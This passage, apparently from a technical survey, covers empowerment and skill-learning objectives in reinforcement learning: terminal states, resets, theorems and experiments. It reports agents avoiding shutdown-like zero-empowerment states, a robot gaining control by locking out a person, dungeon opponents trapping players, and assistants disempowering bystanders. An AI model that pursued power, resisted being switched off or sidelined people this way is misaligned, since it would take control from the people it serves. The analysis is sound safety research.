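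The choice of objective therefore affects both how many skills enter the terminal state and when they enter it. An objective that uses whole paths favours late entry, while one that scores every state favours immediate entry, because the skill becomes recognizable sooner. If the objective uses only the final state, the timing makes no difference. An experimenter who looked only at the first few steps of long episodes could wrongly conclude that skills trained on whole paths avoid D, when a third of them end there.

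### Reward after the terminal state

Many simulators stop an episode when the agent reaches a terminal state, and this changes what the agent learns. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues discuss the case in which every skill eventually reaches the same absorbing state, such as one where all the agent's sensors are broken. Every skill then earns zero reward, so stopping the episode and giving no further reward has the same effect as letting it continue.

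That equivalence fails if only one skill goes to the terminal state. In the four-state world, the D skill would earn 2 bits at every step it spent in D, or 20 bits over ten steps, as much as the only skill to settle in B. If the simulator stops the episode on arrival, the D skill collects at most 2 bits. Stopping early discourages skills from entering D, although D itself is unchanged.

The term −log p(z) in the reward matters for a similar reason. When p(z) is fixed and uniform, the term is a constant, so removing it doesn't change the mutual information. But the remaining reward, log q(z | s), is never positive, and the authors note that an optimal agent would then end the episode as soon as it could. If the term is included and the classifier does better than chance, they expect the reward to be never negative, which encourages the agent to stay alive. So when an agent can end the episode,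 this constant can determine whether it tries to survive, even though it carries no information about skills.

Their method's bonus for random actions also favours terminal states if the episode continues after the agent reaches one. A skill in D can act at random and remain perfectly recognizable, because none of its actions has any effect, whereas a skill that has settled in B would enter states that belong to other skills. With four actions and the weight of 0.1 they used, this advantage is at most 0.2 bits per step.

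The same paper also suggests that designers show the classifier only part of the state, such as the position of a robot's centre of mass. If a wrecked robot at C then looked the same as a working robot at C, wrecking it would no longer create a new outcome, so the objective would neither favour nor discourage the damage, much as with too few codes. Showing the classifier the agent's actions could have the opposite effect, because a trapped agent could keep signalling its code with motions that achieve nothing.

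### Start states and resets

Ji and colleagues note that skills learned from a fixed start state are specific to that state. In the four-state world, however, varying the start makes little difference. If episodes begin at random in A, B or C, all four endings are still available and the result is the same. If they begin in D a quarter of the time, the other skills are sometimes stuck there too. This makes the D skill somewhat harder to identify, but its ideal share falls only from 25% to 22%.

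Resets matter much more. Suppose the agent starts at A once and then draws a new code after each episode without being reset. With the four ideal skills, it enters D after four episodes on average, and its chance of still being outside D after ten is under 6%. Once it is in D, every code has the same result, so the skills convey no information.

Whether an ideal agent would avoid this depends on what it maximizes over its life. If it maximizes the information that all its codes together convey, the calculation is the same as for paths, with episodes in place of steps. In a life of three episodes, it enters D in the first episode with probability 1/40. However long it lives, it loses less than 0.585 bits in total by never entering D. It therefore has strong reasons to postpone this irreversible step and only a weak reason to take it at the end.

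For agents that run one skill after another without returning to the start, Ji and colleagues define a different quantity, which measures how much the first skill reveals about where the agent is later. Suppose that after each skill, the observer has a 50% chance of checking where the agent is, and otherwise the agent draws another skill. With equally likely skills for A, B and C, the first skill conveys only 0.33 bits, because later skills overwrite its effect. Adding D as a fourth equally likely skill raises this to 0.74 bits, because no later skill can undo reaching D. So an agent that seeks a lasting effect from its current choice has more reason to take an irreversible step when there are no resets.

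Ordinary skill-learning algorithms do neither calculation if they count each skill's rewards only until the next code. The D skill then gets its full reward within its own episode, and training never penalizes it for ruining later episodes. If someone switched off the resets and changed nothing else, the agent would probably get stuck in D, since it would have had no reason to avoid it. To teach avoidance, the algorithm would have to include rewards from after the code changes in its estimates of future reward.

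### Experiments without resets

Agents with ordinary tasks do get stuck in this way. In *REVERSAL-BENCH*, Shaik and Venkataraman (2026) built robot simulations in which they could enlarge a trap without changing the goal. In one, a point has to move past a region that pulls it in with more force than it can resist. Agents that learned without resets ended up trapped in 63% of test runs when the region was fairly small, and in 93% when it was largest. Agents that had resets kept learning and stayed out. When Shaik and Venkataraman weakened the pull so that agents could escape, the reset-free methods they compared had no permanent failures.

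A safety filter that used the simulator to check which states were recoverable kept the agent out of the small trap every time, and the agent still always reached its goal. The unfiltered agents got stuck even though this also reduced their task reward, so training without resets does not by itself make agents cautious. One method that planned with a learned model of the world did learn to get past the trap, after falling into it during exploration.

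Shaik and Venkataraman explain the failures by multiplying the chances of surviving each step. If the risk of an irreversible mistake at step t is εₜ, the chance of surviving every step is (1 − ε₀)(1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂)⋯. This shrinks to zero if the risk never falls below some fixed level above zero. An agent that learns quickly enough can keep the chance above zero. For example, if its risk starts at a quarter and halves at each step, it has a 58% chance of surviving forever.

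None of those agents learned skills by mutual information. Xu, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Continual Learning of Control Primitives*, compared skill learning with and without resets on a simulated four-legged robot. They ran the method of Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues and a related one called DADS, which rewards skills whose next states are both predictable and distinguishable. Both methods learned to walk short distances in various directions with resets, but generally failed to learn meaningful skills without them. The experiment shows that resets help skill learning, but Xu and colleagues assumed a reversible environment, so it doesn't show how agents trained this way would respond to a permanent trap.

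*Reset-Free Lifelong Learning with Skill-Space Planning* (Lu, Abbeel and colleagues, 2020) comes closest to a direct test. Its agent learned skills with a version of the DADS reward and was never reset to a start state. In one grid world, it had to reach goals while avoiding pits that would trap it until the map next changed, which happened every 100 steps. It easily avoided getting stuck, but so did the other planning agents in the comparison, including one that planned over single actions instead of skills. The planner chose what to do by predicting task reward, which is enough to explain why the agent avoided the pits.

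Lu and colleagues also used something close to resets when training the skills themselves. They trained them in a learned model of the world, starting each short practice run from a state drawn from the agent's memory. The agent could therefore fall into a pit in one simulated run and begin the next somewhere else.

There seems to be no published experiment on skill learning with permanent traps, no resets and no task reward. The four-state world would be enough for a first experiment. An algorithm that stops counting reward when the code changes should keep a skill that enters D until the agent is trapped, while one that counts the information from all later codes should make the agent delay entering D for as long as possible.

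## Proofs about policies that seek empowered states

An empowerment-seeking policy receives a reward at each state it visits, equal to that state's potential empowerment. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues prove several theorems about what this reward measures and what an agent gains from being in states where it is high.

### Empowerment as a radius

Suppose a forecaster has to predict where an agent will be without knowing which policy it will follow. The forecaster announces a probability distribution q over states. The agent then picks the policy that makes the forecast look worst. If that policy's occupancy is p, the forecaster loses D(p ‖ q) bits. The smallest worst-case loss that any forecast can guarantee equals the potential empowerment of the agent's starting state:

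Potential(s₀) = min over q of max over p in P(s₀) of D(p ‖ q)

Here P(s₀) is the polytope of occupancies that the agent can achieve from s₀. The best forecast q is the centre of this polytope, and potential empowerment is its radius.

For example, suppose a hallway leads to four rooms and the agent will settle in one of them. If we ignore the discount, the best forecast gives each room a probability of 1/4, and the forecaster loses log₂ 4, or 2 bits, whichever room the agent picks. A forecaster who favoured one room would lose more if the agent chose another. If the agent is already locked in a room, the forecaster names that room and loses nothing, so the radius is zero.

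The proof starts from the identity that, for any forecast q, the average loss over a set of skills is their mutual information plus D(ρ ‖ q), where ρ is their average occupancy. Under the best forecast, no skill has a loss greater than the potential empowerment C, but an ideal set of skills has an average loss of at least C. Therefore D(ρ ‖ q) must be zero for the ideal set, the best forecast is that set's average occupancy, and every skill in the set has a loss of exactly C. The theorem also covers random transitions and continuous worlds.

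Ji and colleagues call states with a large radius "central", but the centre in the theorem is a probability distribution, not a location. A room at the edge of a building would have a large radius if one-way chutes led from it to every other room, while a locked room in the middle would have a radius of zero. In one of their grid experiments, the agent must be carrying a key to be in the most central state. Their scalable algorithm, presented in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, likewise looks for good starting points for skills, wherever they are.

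### Time saved by committing to a skill

A second theorem expresses potential empowerment as time saved. Suppose the agent makes repeated attempts from s₀, and each attempt stops at a random moment, with probability 1 − γ before every step. Let H(g) be the number of attempts until one stops in state g. If the agent draws a new skill for every attempt, H(g) averages 1/ρ(g). If it always uses skill z, the average is 1/ρ(g | z). Then

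Potential(s₀) = max over π of the average of [ log₂ E[H(g)] − log₂ E[H(g | z)] ]

where E is the expected value and the outer average is over skills and the states where they stop.

In the hallway with four rooms and γ at 0.9, an attempt with a random skill stops in a given room 22.5% of the time, so reaching that room takes 4.4 attempts on average, compared with 1.1 with the right skill. Committing to the right skill therefore makes the search four times faster, a gain of 2 bits. One attempt in ten stops in the hallway, where committing to a skill gives no speedup, so the average gain is 1.8 bits.

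This form helps explain why doorways score well. In a row of three squares where the agent can stay put or move to a neighbouring square, the middle square has 0.58 bits of potential empowerment and each end square has 0.39 when γ is 0.5. The agent can reach either end directly from the middle, but it has to cross the middle to get from one end to the other. Some attempts at a skill whose target is the far end therefore stop in the middle, where they look like attempts at a skill whose target is the middle.

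The advantage shrinks as the agent becomes more patient. When γ is 0.9, the scores are 1.26 and 1.13 bits, and both approach log₂ 3 as γ approaches 1. The difference between states also disappears in this limit in any deterministic world where the agent can travel between any two states and stay in any of them. A very patient agent would be almost indifferent between a doorway and a corner of the same building, but would still care whether it went through a one-way door.

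Ji and colleagues title this theorem "Bottleneck states are high potential empowerment states", but the formula only rewrites the mutual information and does not distinguish doorways from other states. Their evidence about doorways comes from computations on grids. They also prove a version for agents that run one skill after another, which replaces the number of attempts with a "temporal distance". This distance still makes sense in continuous worlds, where the chance of hitting one exact point is zero.

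### Counting reachable states

The link between empowerment and survival is clearest in a deterministic world with a fixed horizon of H steps. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment – an Introduction*, observed that empowerment is then the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach:

Potential(s) = log₂ (number of states reachable from s in exactly H steps)

Each sequence of actions leads to one final state, so the mutual information between actions and final state equals the uncertainty about the final state. With n reachable states, that uncertainty is at most log₂ n. The agent achieves this maximum by picking one sequence for each reachable state and choosing among those sequences with equal probability.

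An agent in a terminal state can reach only one state, so its empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0. No state has lower empowerment, because mutual information is never negative. Entering a terminal state therefore can't be optimal if another action leads to a state with positive empowerment. The same applies to being switched off, even if the world keeps changing, because the agent's choices no longer affect what happens.

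Unlike the terminal-state theorem of Turner and colleagues, this argument does not count reward functions.

An agent may risk ending up in a state that scores zero if the alternative outcome scores high enough. Suppose a robot in a hallway can stay, enter either of two side rooms or jump across a gap. Beyond the gap are 1,024 positions, each one step from all the others, but the jump may wreck the robot, which would leave it with a score of zero. With a horizon of one step, the hallway scores 2 bits, because an observer can tell from the result which of the four actions the robot took, and each position beyond the gap scores 10 bits. If the side rooms score no higher than the hallway, the robot maximizes its expected score by jumping whenever the risk of being wrecked is below 80%.

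A long horizon can reverse this choice. The skills available in the hallway then include jumping and then going to any particular position on the far side. At a 50% risk, those skills alone convey 5 bits, which is also the average empowerment after a jump. The hallway's other options raise its empowerment to 5.13 bits, so the robot stays there. The risk an empowerment-seeking policy accepts therefore depends on the horizon its designers choose.

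### What empowerment guarantees about later tasks

Salge and his co-authors conjectured that empowerment would prepare an agent for a wide range of goals. The guarantee for discrete worlds mentioned earlier is a version of this. An agent first learns a set of skills from s₀. Someone then draws a reward function at random, and the agent runs whichever skill earns the most. The rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero, so an agent with only one policy would earn nothing on average. If J is the average reward of the agent that can choose, then

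J(s₀) ≥ I(Z ; S₊ | S₀ = s₀) / (c√(2π)), with c ≈ 0.8

The formula uses natural logarithms. In bits, each bit of mutual information guarantees an average reward of at least 0.34.

The variance of each state's reward equals the number of states. With this scaling, the result doesn't depend on how finely the world is divided into states, because splitting every state into two identical halves leaves the distribution of returns unchanged.

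The proof has two steps. First, the best skill does at least as well as any given skill and the average over all skills. If the given skill's occupancy is far from the average, the two will often earn different returns under random rewards, and the agent gains from picking the better one. Second, mutual information can be large only if some skills' occupancies are far from the average.

The guarantee is loose when there are many outcomes. If we count only time spent at the targets, the true value of J for two perfectly reachable targets is 0.80 and the bound is 0.34. For sixteen targets, J is 7.1 and the bound is 1.4. Turner makes a similar link to POWER in his thesis, noting that in a deterministic world an agent can at least choose the best of the states it can reach after a given number of steps.

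### Where the guarantee fails

A higher lower bound on J does not imply a higher J. In Ji and colleagues' version of the earlier example with two reliable and three unreliable actions, each unreliable action succeeds with probability 23/30. The reliable state has 1 bit of empowerment and a J of 0.80, while the unreliable state has 0.57 bits and a J of 0.95.

This particular reversal depends on how the rewards are scaled, because their variance is 2 in the first case and 3 in the second. If both states belonged to one world with the same reward variance, the first would do slightly better (0.56 standard deviations versus 0.55). At the 85% success rate used earlier, though, the unreliable state does better even with equal variance (0.66 standard deviations versus 0.56).

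The guarantee fails in continuous worlds with smooth rewards. Suppose a robot arm can stop at any of 1,024 distinguishable points within a millimetre of some position. Ignoring the discount, it has 10 bits of empowerment. If the reward changes by at most one unit per metre, stopping at the best point earns at most 0.002 units more than stopping at the worst. With infinitely many distinguishable points in the same space, empowerment would be infinite, but the choice of point would still barely affect the reward. Adding noise to the arm's sensor would make empowerment finite, but the number of bits would then depend on how much noise the designers added.

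Rewards that favour some states cause a different failure, even in discrete worlds. If each of an agent's skills leads to a different room, but all the rooms always have equal rewards, the choice of skill doesn't affect the reward. Ji and colleagues prove that J can be zero for any number of perfectly distinguishable skills, however much the rewards vary overall. In general, their bound shrinks as the variance of the rewards in the direction where they vary least shrinks, and it guarantees nothing when that variance is zero.

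### Empowerment and ordinary power

In ordinary speech, powerful people can get what they want, sometimes over other people's objections. Empowerment is defined without reference to what anyone wants, and the mathematical link between empowerment and getting what one wants depends on which outcomes count as goals.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that a person who can reliably attain many different goals must have high empowerment. Their proof uses what they call "goal revelation", the number of bits that a person's path reveals about the goal they were pursuing. To succeed reliably, a person must take different paths for different goals, which sets a minimum for goal revelation. Empowerment can't be lower than goal revelation, so it has at least the same minimum.

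Neither step works in reverse. A person may have high empowerment over things unrelated to their goals, as with the earlier board of switches. A person's actions can also reveal their goal without achieving it. If someone scrambles the buttons in a lift, an observer who knows the new wiring can still work out where each passenger wanted to go, but every passenger ends up on the wrong floor. Passengers who learned the wiring would regain control, so this failure affects those who keep pressing the same buttons as before. Even in random one-step worlds that ruled out both problems, the three measures agreed on the best state only about half the time.

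The relationship is closer when every outcome counts as a goal. For one-step choices by a fully rational person, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proves an inequality in the other direction, in which a version of empowerment that penalizes unpredictable results never exceeds a measure of goal attainment. Like the theorem of Ji and colleagues, this result links empowerment to success by treating all outcomes alike.

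*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) suggests why no single number will measure power to everyone's satisfaction. A wealthy person who is housebound and a poor person who can travel each have options that the other lacks. Deciding which of them has more power requires a further input, such as a utility function.

In Tarsney's sense of power, one person can have absolute power without reducing anyone else's. He describes a group ordering pizza in which everyone would defer to anyone who suggested a topping, so each of them has absolute power over the order. Empowerment is not a fixed total either, but other people can still reduce an agent's empowerment. If someone reverses a robot's choice between two rooms a quarter of the time, without the robot knowing when, its empowerment falls from 1 bit to 0.19, just as it did on the slippery floor. The robot would gain 0.81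 bits by locking that person out. Someone who reliably carried out the robot's requests would instead increase its empowerment, so the robot would have a reason to keep them around.

None of the theorems determines which effect is larger. Thorstad makes a related point about POWER in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. An agent can put itself in a better position to achieve its goals without disempowering anyone, since its goal might be to save the whales.

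### Does an ideal agent seek power for its own sake?

An agent seeks power instrumentally if it wants power to get something else, and intrinsically if it values power for its own sake. Suppose an agent can enter a sealed room where it will receive the highest possible reward forever but will never have another choice. An instrumental power-seeker goes in, since it has no further use for power. An agent that also values control might refuse. If each step gives 1 unit of reward inside the room, and no reward but 2 bits of empowerment outside, the agent stays out whenever it values a bit at more than half a unit of reward.

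Many researchers think reward-maximizing agents seek power for instrumental reasons. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that an ideal agent would also seek power intrinsically. Their ideal is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a perfect learner. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about its environment, updates their weights as evidence arrives, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it. Their argument uses a variant called Self-AIXI, which learns to predict its own actions with a weighted mixture of policies, written ζ, instead of searching through every possible plan. Under certain assumptions, its performance approaches AIXI's.

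Hayashi and Takahashi add a penalty for the divergence between ζ and the optimal policy, π*. They then derive an equation of the form

Variational empowerment = I(actions ; future) − total of D(π* ‖ ζ)

where the total is over the steps in the agent's planning horizon. Variational empowerment is the kind of lower bound that skill learning gets from a classifier. As Self-AIXI learns, ζ approaches π* and the divergence shrinks to zero. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that AIXI "emerges as an agent that maximizes empowerment".

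This does not follow, because shrinking the divergence brings the bound closer to the mutual information without increasing the mutual information itself. On the slippery floor, replacing an overconfident classifier with an accurate one raises the bound from 0.06 bits to 0.19, although the robot slips just as often. To get more than 0.19 bits, the robot would have to find a less slippery floor.

The sealed room is a counterexample to the conclusion itself. If the reward is 1 per step inside the room and 0 everywhere else, AIXI enters the room once it is confident of this. Self-AIXI learns to predict that behaviour, so the divergence goes to zero and the bound becomes exact. But the mutual information inside the room is zero, so an agent that satisfies the condition for "maximizing" variational empowerment has no control.

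The derivation also switches from one mutual information to another. Hayashi and Takahashi define empowerment as a maximum over all ways of choosing actions, but compute the divergence using the optimal policy, which depends on reward. If that policy always takes the same action in the same situation, its actions convey no information in a deterministic world, however many options the agent has. Their equation also treats two kinds of prediction as equivalent. A classifier in skill learning infers a choice from its outcome, while ζ predicts an action from what happened before it.

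The penalty also doesn't necessarily affect behaviour. Hayashi and Takahashi note in their appendix that when the optimal policy is deterministic, the penalty can be the same for every action, and the agent then chooses by estimated reward alone. They also argue that Self-AIXI eventually performs as well as AIXI. AIXI maximizes reward by definition, so any power-seeking it needs to do that is instrumental.

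Their example of intrinsic power-seeking is an agent choosing between two regions that offer the same short-term reward but different amounts of control. An agent with an empowerment bonus would prefer the region with more control because its designers included the bonus. AIXI might make the same choice if it expected more control to bring more reward later, but that preference would again be instrumental.

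Hayashi and Takahashi also connect AIXI to curiosity, arguing that its planning includes a drive to reduce uncertainty. But curiosity can conflict with keeping options open. For example, if an agent can learn what is in a sealed room only by entering it and never leaving, a sufficiently curious agent will go in, while an agent that seeks empowerment will stay outside.

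## Experiments in small worlds where empowerment can be computed

In a small enough world, researchers can compute or closely estimate the empowerment of every state, then observe where an agent goes when it seeks higher empowerment. Most of these experiments use the original measure, which is based on fixed sequences of actions. Most of the agents are greedy, meaning that at each step they take the action that leads to the next state with the highest empowerment. Unlike an empowerment-seeking policy, a greedy agent doesn't maximize its total empowerment over time, so it can get stuck in a state that has more empowerment than any neighboring state but less than some states farther away.

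### Survival and balance

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, simulated a cart on a straight track with a pole hinged to its top. The agent could push the cart either way with a force of 10 newtons, and it sensed only the pole's angle, sorted into 101 bins. Empowerment was the capacity of the channel from the 1,024 possible sequences of ten pushes to the final angle. Beyond a critical lean, the pole falls whatever the agent does, so empowerment is zero. An agent that greedily maximized empowerment balanced the pole, although balance was not part of its objective.

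The agent kept the pole upright, the most empowered state that it could reach and hold. A pole that leaned to one side while swinging back up had 0.07 bits more empowerment, but the agent's pushes could not bring the pole into that state.

Harder balancing problems gave similar results. In *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, Jung, Polani and Stone (2012) started a pendulum hanging down, with a motor too weak to lift it in one go. Looking three actions ahead, the greedy agent swung the pendulum back and forth until it was upright, then held it there. It took nearly the same path as a controller explicitly given the goal of raising the pendulum as fast as possible. They also simulated a bicycle that falls when it leans more than 12 degrees, after which no action has any effect. The agent kept it up for 20 seconds from a wide range of starting positions, and many of the failures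 were physically unavoidable.

Jung and his co-authors also simulated an "acrobot", a gymnast that hangs from a bar and can only bend at the hips. It swung up into a handstand and stayed there. One of its three actions was a ready-made "balance" action, which they took from a conventional controller. That action is useless far from a handstand, so it explains part of the balancing but not the swing-up.

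In *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (2023), a pendulum agent pushed as hard as it could for 10 to 13 seconds, depending on the version of empowerment, and then needed only tiny corrections to stay upright. An agent with unlimited force could push such a system into any state, so the upright position probably has higher empowerment only because the motor is weak.

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, tested survival more literally in a block world inspired by Minecraft. The agent can move, pick up or place a block of earth, destroy the block it is carrying, or do nothing. If it comes next to lava, it dies, and from then on its move commands do nothing. To score a state, the agent simulates 1,000 random sequences of 15 actions and counts the different places where it ends up.

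In one test, lava spread across the world from the opposite corner, advancing every five turns. The agent did not react at first, because the lava cut off few places. Later it usually built a small island of earth to stand on. In other runs it dug a cave and sealed the roof, or stopped the lava with a dam and a trench. It survived all of about 50 trials, though its true death rate could be as high as about 6%.

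In all these worlds, the designers represented failure as a state where actions make little or no difference, so failure has low empowerment by definition. The experiments also show that a greedy agent that looks only a short way ahead can reach safety. Jung and colleagues say that their tasks all involve staying alive in some sense, and that their agent would fail if the goal were to hold the pendulum at a slant.

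In *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, Catenacci Volpi and Polani handle such goals by computing the most empowerment an agent can have while keeping its average reward at or above a chosen minimum. Suppose an agent can go to any of four rooms, and only one gives a reward of 1. The agent has 2 bits of empowerment with no minimum, and none if it must earn the full reward every time. If it must average only half the reward, it can have 1.79 bits by going to the rewarding room half the time and dividing its other visits equally. The task therefore takes away little of the agent's control unless the agent must perform it much more than half the time.

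### Positions of influence

Ji and colleagues computed the potential empowerment of every square in an open 5×5 room. The agent they trained to maximize the discounted total of these values went to the centre.

In an 8×8 grid with walls and narrow openings, the best position depended on the discount factor γ. At γ = 0.5, where the agent looks one step ahead on average, the highest values were at the central door in one map and in the middle of each half in another. At γ = 0.95, where it looks 19 steps ahead on average, the high values moved with the door's position. This advantage disappears again as γ approaches 1, so doorways are favored only when the agent looks far enough ahead to use both rooms but not so far that the walk between them stops mattering.

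An agent's empowerment in a place also depends on what it can do there. Jung and colleagues mapped empowerment over three steps in a standard test problem where a taxi picks up a passenger in a 5×5 grid and drives to a destination. Empowerment ranged from about 2.2 to 4.0 bits. It was generally high in the centre and low in the corners, but it rose near a waiting passenger and, once the passenger was in the car, near the destination. Part of the rise at the destination comes from a simulation rule that resets the world and moves the taxi to the centre after a delivery, which counts as one more distinct outcome.

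The taxi and doorway maps show which positions have high empowerment, but not whether a greedy agent would reach them. With a look-ahead of three steps, a passenger on the far side of the grid doesn't affect empowerment. Jung and colleagues expect greedy agents to miss such opportunities when they lie beyond the look-ahead.

### Tools and changes to the surroundings

In another of Ji and colleagues' grids, the agent starts at the bottom of a hallway with a key at the top, and it can't enter the shaded areas without the key. With γ at 0.99, the trained agent fetched the key and then went to the centre. This is a simple case of gathering a resource because it widens what the agent can do. There was only one key and no competition for it, so the experiment doesn't test whether an agent would hoard resources or take them from others.

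Agents that can alter their surroundings do so in ways that suit their bodies. Salge and colleagues put three kinds of agent, one at a time, into a world 3 blocks wide, 3 deep and 8 high, with earth filling the bottom five levels. Each agent acted for 1,000 turns. An agent that could climb one block at a time dug down and used the earth to build staircases. A flying agent dug out the central column and destroyed the blocks, because they only obstructed it.

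An agent that could not climb usually stayed where it was, since digging down would have trapped it. Its score still counted most of the places underground, because it could dig to them. Like the robot at the top of the stairs, it benefited from having an irreversible option as long as it didn't use it. Salge and colleagues mention a variant called "sustainable empowerment", which counts only the states from which the agent could return.

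In a world divided by a stream of lava, an agent that greedily increased its empowerment picked up a block, placed it over the stream and crossed to the larger side. It did this without planning a bridge, because carrying the block and then putting it down each gave it more places to go, and so raised its empowerment slightly. A greedy agent probably could not build something that reduced its options until the last block was in place.

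Empowerment can also guide changes to an agent's body. Klyubin and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm to design sensors for an agent near a signal source, scoring each design by the empowerment it gave the agent over four steps. Up to 11 squares from the source, the best designs were clusters of detectors that roughly measured the agent's displacement from it. Further out, they were arcs that measured only the direction of that displacement. The experimenters' algorithm, rather than the agent itself, made all the changes.

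### How the results depend on the designers

Nearly all of these agents had an accurate model of their world from the start. Designers also chose how far ahead the agents looked and which differences between outcomes counted.

| Experiment | Model | Look-ahead | What counts as an outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole (Klyubin and colleagues) | Supplied | 10 actions | Angle of the pole |
| Pendulum, bicycle and acrobot (Jung and colleagues) | Supplied, except in one pendulum test | 3 to 5 actions | Full state, with added noise |
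| Taxi (Jung and colleagues) | Supplied | 3 actions | Full state |
| Block world (Salge and colleagues) | Supplied | 15 actions | Agent's location |
| Key (Ji and colleagues) | Supplied | γ = 0.99 | Full state |
| Doorways (Ji and colleagues) | Supplied | γ = 0.5 or 0.95 | Full state |

Jung and colleagues report that, for each task, they informally looked for the shortest look-ahead that produced the desired behaviour. They also had to add noise, because in a continuous world without noise every sequence of actions has a slightly different result, so all states get the maximum score. Too much noise hides the differences between actions. They found no better way to set the noise, look-ahead and step length together than trial and error. Their results therefore show that some settings produce balancing, but are little evidence of how an agent with arbitrary settings would behave.

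The choice of outcomes matters just as much. The block-world agent counted only its own location as an outcome, so it valued earth only as something to stand on, dig through or move out of the way. Salge and colleagues suggest that an agent that also sensed the blocks around it might build a greater variety of structures. Their method samples action sequences at random, so the agent also favours places it can reach in many ways. If one sequence in a thousand leads to a place, 1,000 random samples will find it only 63% of the time.

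Agents can seek empowerment without being given a model of their world. Jung and colleagues' agent, the exception in the table, learned the pendulum's dynamics as it went and reached its final level of performance after three episodes. A standard algorithm, which also had to learn the cost function for the task, took between 23 and 165 episodes. But Jung and colleagues also raised the score of any action whose result the model could not predict well, so empowerment was not the agent's only guide. Without a correction like this, an agent may avoid a place it could control well, because it has not explored enough to know what its actions would do there. *Unsupervised Real-Time Control through Variational Empowerment* (2017) also reports a reliable pendulum swing-up with unknown dynamics. According to *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape*, Mohamed and Rezende (2015) approximated the original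 measure without using a model at all.

### Hostile and helpful agents

A second agent makes it necessary to separate control over the world from control over others. An agent can have a lot of influence over what it senses itself and very little over what the other agent senses. Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018), in *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, call the latter "transfer empowerment". They used both quantities, along with the player's own empowerment, to control an opponent in a dungeon game:

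Score = 0.5 × own empowerment − 0.5 × player's empowerment + 0.1 × transfer empowerment

The opponent looked three steps ahead and assumed that the player would act at random. When it could push, it pushed the player into lava and blocked every way back. When it could also heal the player, it kept the player alive but too weak to escape, because being able to control a live player added to its own empowerment. When the designers gave the opponent's own empowerment less weight, it let the player die.

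In an arena with a single healing tile, the opponent took the tile when its health ran low and pushed the player off if necessary. All the configurations that Guckelsberger and his co-authors describe reward the opponent for weakening the player, so this apparent competition for a resource doesn't show what an agent would do if it cared only about its own empowerment. The designers also made injured characters' actions fail more often, so that injuries lowered empowerment even over three steps. The study is qualitative, with a few chosen scenarios and no success rates.

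An agent can reduce someone's control even if nothing in its objective rewards doing so. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained one assistant to increase a simulated user's effective empowerment and another to infer the user's goal and help with it. The user shared a 5×5 grid with a simulated bystander who had separate goals, and the grid contained walls and movable boxes. They counted the bystander as disempowered if it had less empowerment over an episode than it did with an assistant that acted at random. The table gives the share of layouts where this happened, out of 100 per row.

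| What the assistant can do | Trained to empower the user | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants stood on the bystander's goal or narrowed a passage. Others never freed a bystander who started trapped in a corner. A rate such as 27% of layouts is hard to interpret on its own, because an assistant that acts at random can also get in the way. The differences between the two assistants are more informative because both were tested in the same layouts, but these differences were statistically significant only when the assistant could move any box.

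The power to freeze the bystander made the largest difference. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treats the bystander's movements as interference. They suggest that the empowering assistant has less reason to freeze anyone because its estimates already include the bystander's random movement. This explanation seems incomplete, because random movement still adds noise when the estimates include it, and noise usually lowers empowerment, as it did on the slippery floor.

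Another assistant was trained to maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Across 106 layouts where the assistant trained only on the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander, the new assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user earned significantly less reward as a result.

### When every agent seeks its own empowerment

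The assistant in those tests was not trying to gain control for itself. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, studied agents that each maximize their own empowerment and treat what the others do as interference. With a single control and a single sensor reading, their measure reduces to

Empowerment = ½ log₂ [ 1 + signal / (sensor noise + interference) ]

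where the signal is the variation that the agent itself can produce in the reading. If the signal is 15 and the sensor noise is 1, an agent on its own has 2 bits. If another agent adds interference of 4, it has 1 bit. It could regain control by increasing its own effect or by moving to a state where the other agent affects it less. Influence over the other agent adds nothing to the score.

Shah and colleagues supplied the model, the horizon and the sensors, and limited each agent's total effort. They computed an equilibrium in which no agent could gain by distributing its effort differently. But when choosing its next action, each agent assumed the others would do nothing, so the agents did not plan against one another.

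When two self-empowering agents controlled pendulums joined by a tendon, a dominance hierarchy emerged if one agent was stronger, while agents of similar strength cooperated. This is the most direct evidence here about competition between such agents, and it suggests that one can come to dominate another without being rewarded for it. The agents had no resource to seize and could not switch each other off, so the experiment doesn't test the more alarming predictions of instrumental convergence.

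Agents in a simulated flock of 125 would normally come to share a heading, but self-empowerment produced two bands moving in opposite directions. Shah and colleagues contrast this with Charlesworth and Turner (2019), whose agents maximized the number of different views they could have in future, and stayed together and moved in the same direction. Salge and colleagues describe earlier simulations in which agents that sensed how many others were nearby formed clusters, because they could get different readings only with others around. Whether agents that keep their options open gather or separate thus seems to depend partly on what their designers let them sense.

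## Deep-learning experiments on survival, resources and building

Most of the agents in small worlds had an accurate model of their surroundings and could calculate their empowerment from it. In a larger world, an agent has to learn to estimate its empowerment while it is still learning to act. In *Scaling Empowered Agents* (October 2026), Ji and colleagues trained such agents and tested them on simulated robots and in the survival game Crafter. In Crafter, the agents gathered materials, made tools, put up simple shelters and fought off enemies, although they received no reward from the game.

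### Two policies in one episode

The method trains a set of skills alongside a separate empowerment-seeking policy. Training repeats five steps:

1. The empowerment-seeking policy acts for 100 steps. The state it reaches becomes the start state for a skill.
2. The program draws a random skill code and runs that skill for the rest of the episode, which is 300 steps for the robots and up to 900 in Crafter.
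3. A classifier learns to identify the code from the skill's start state and a state the skill reached later.
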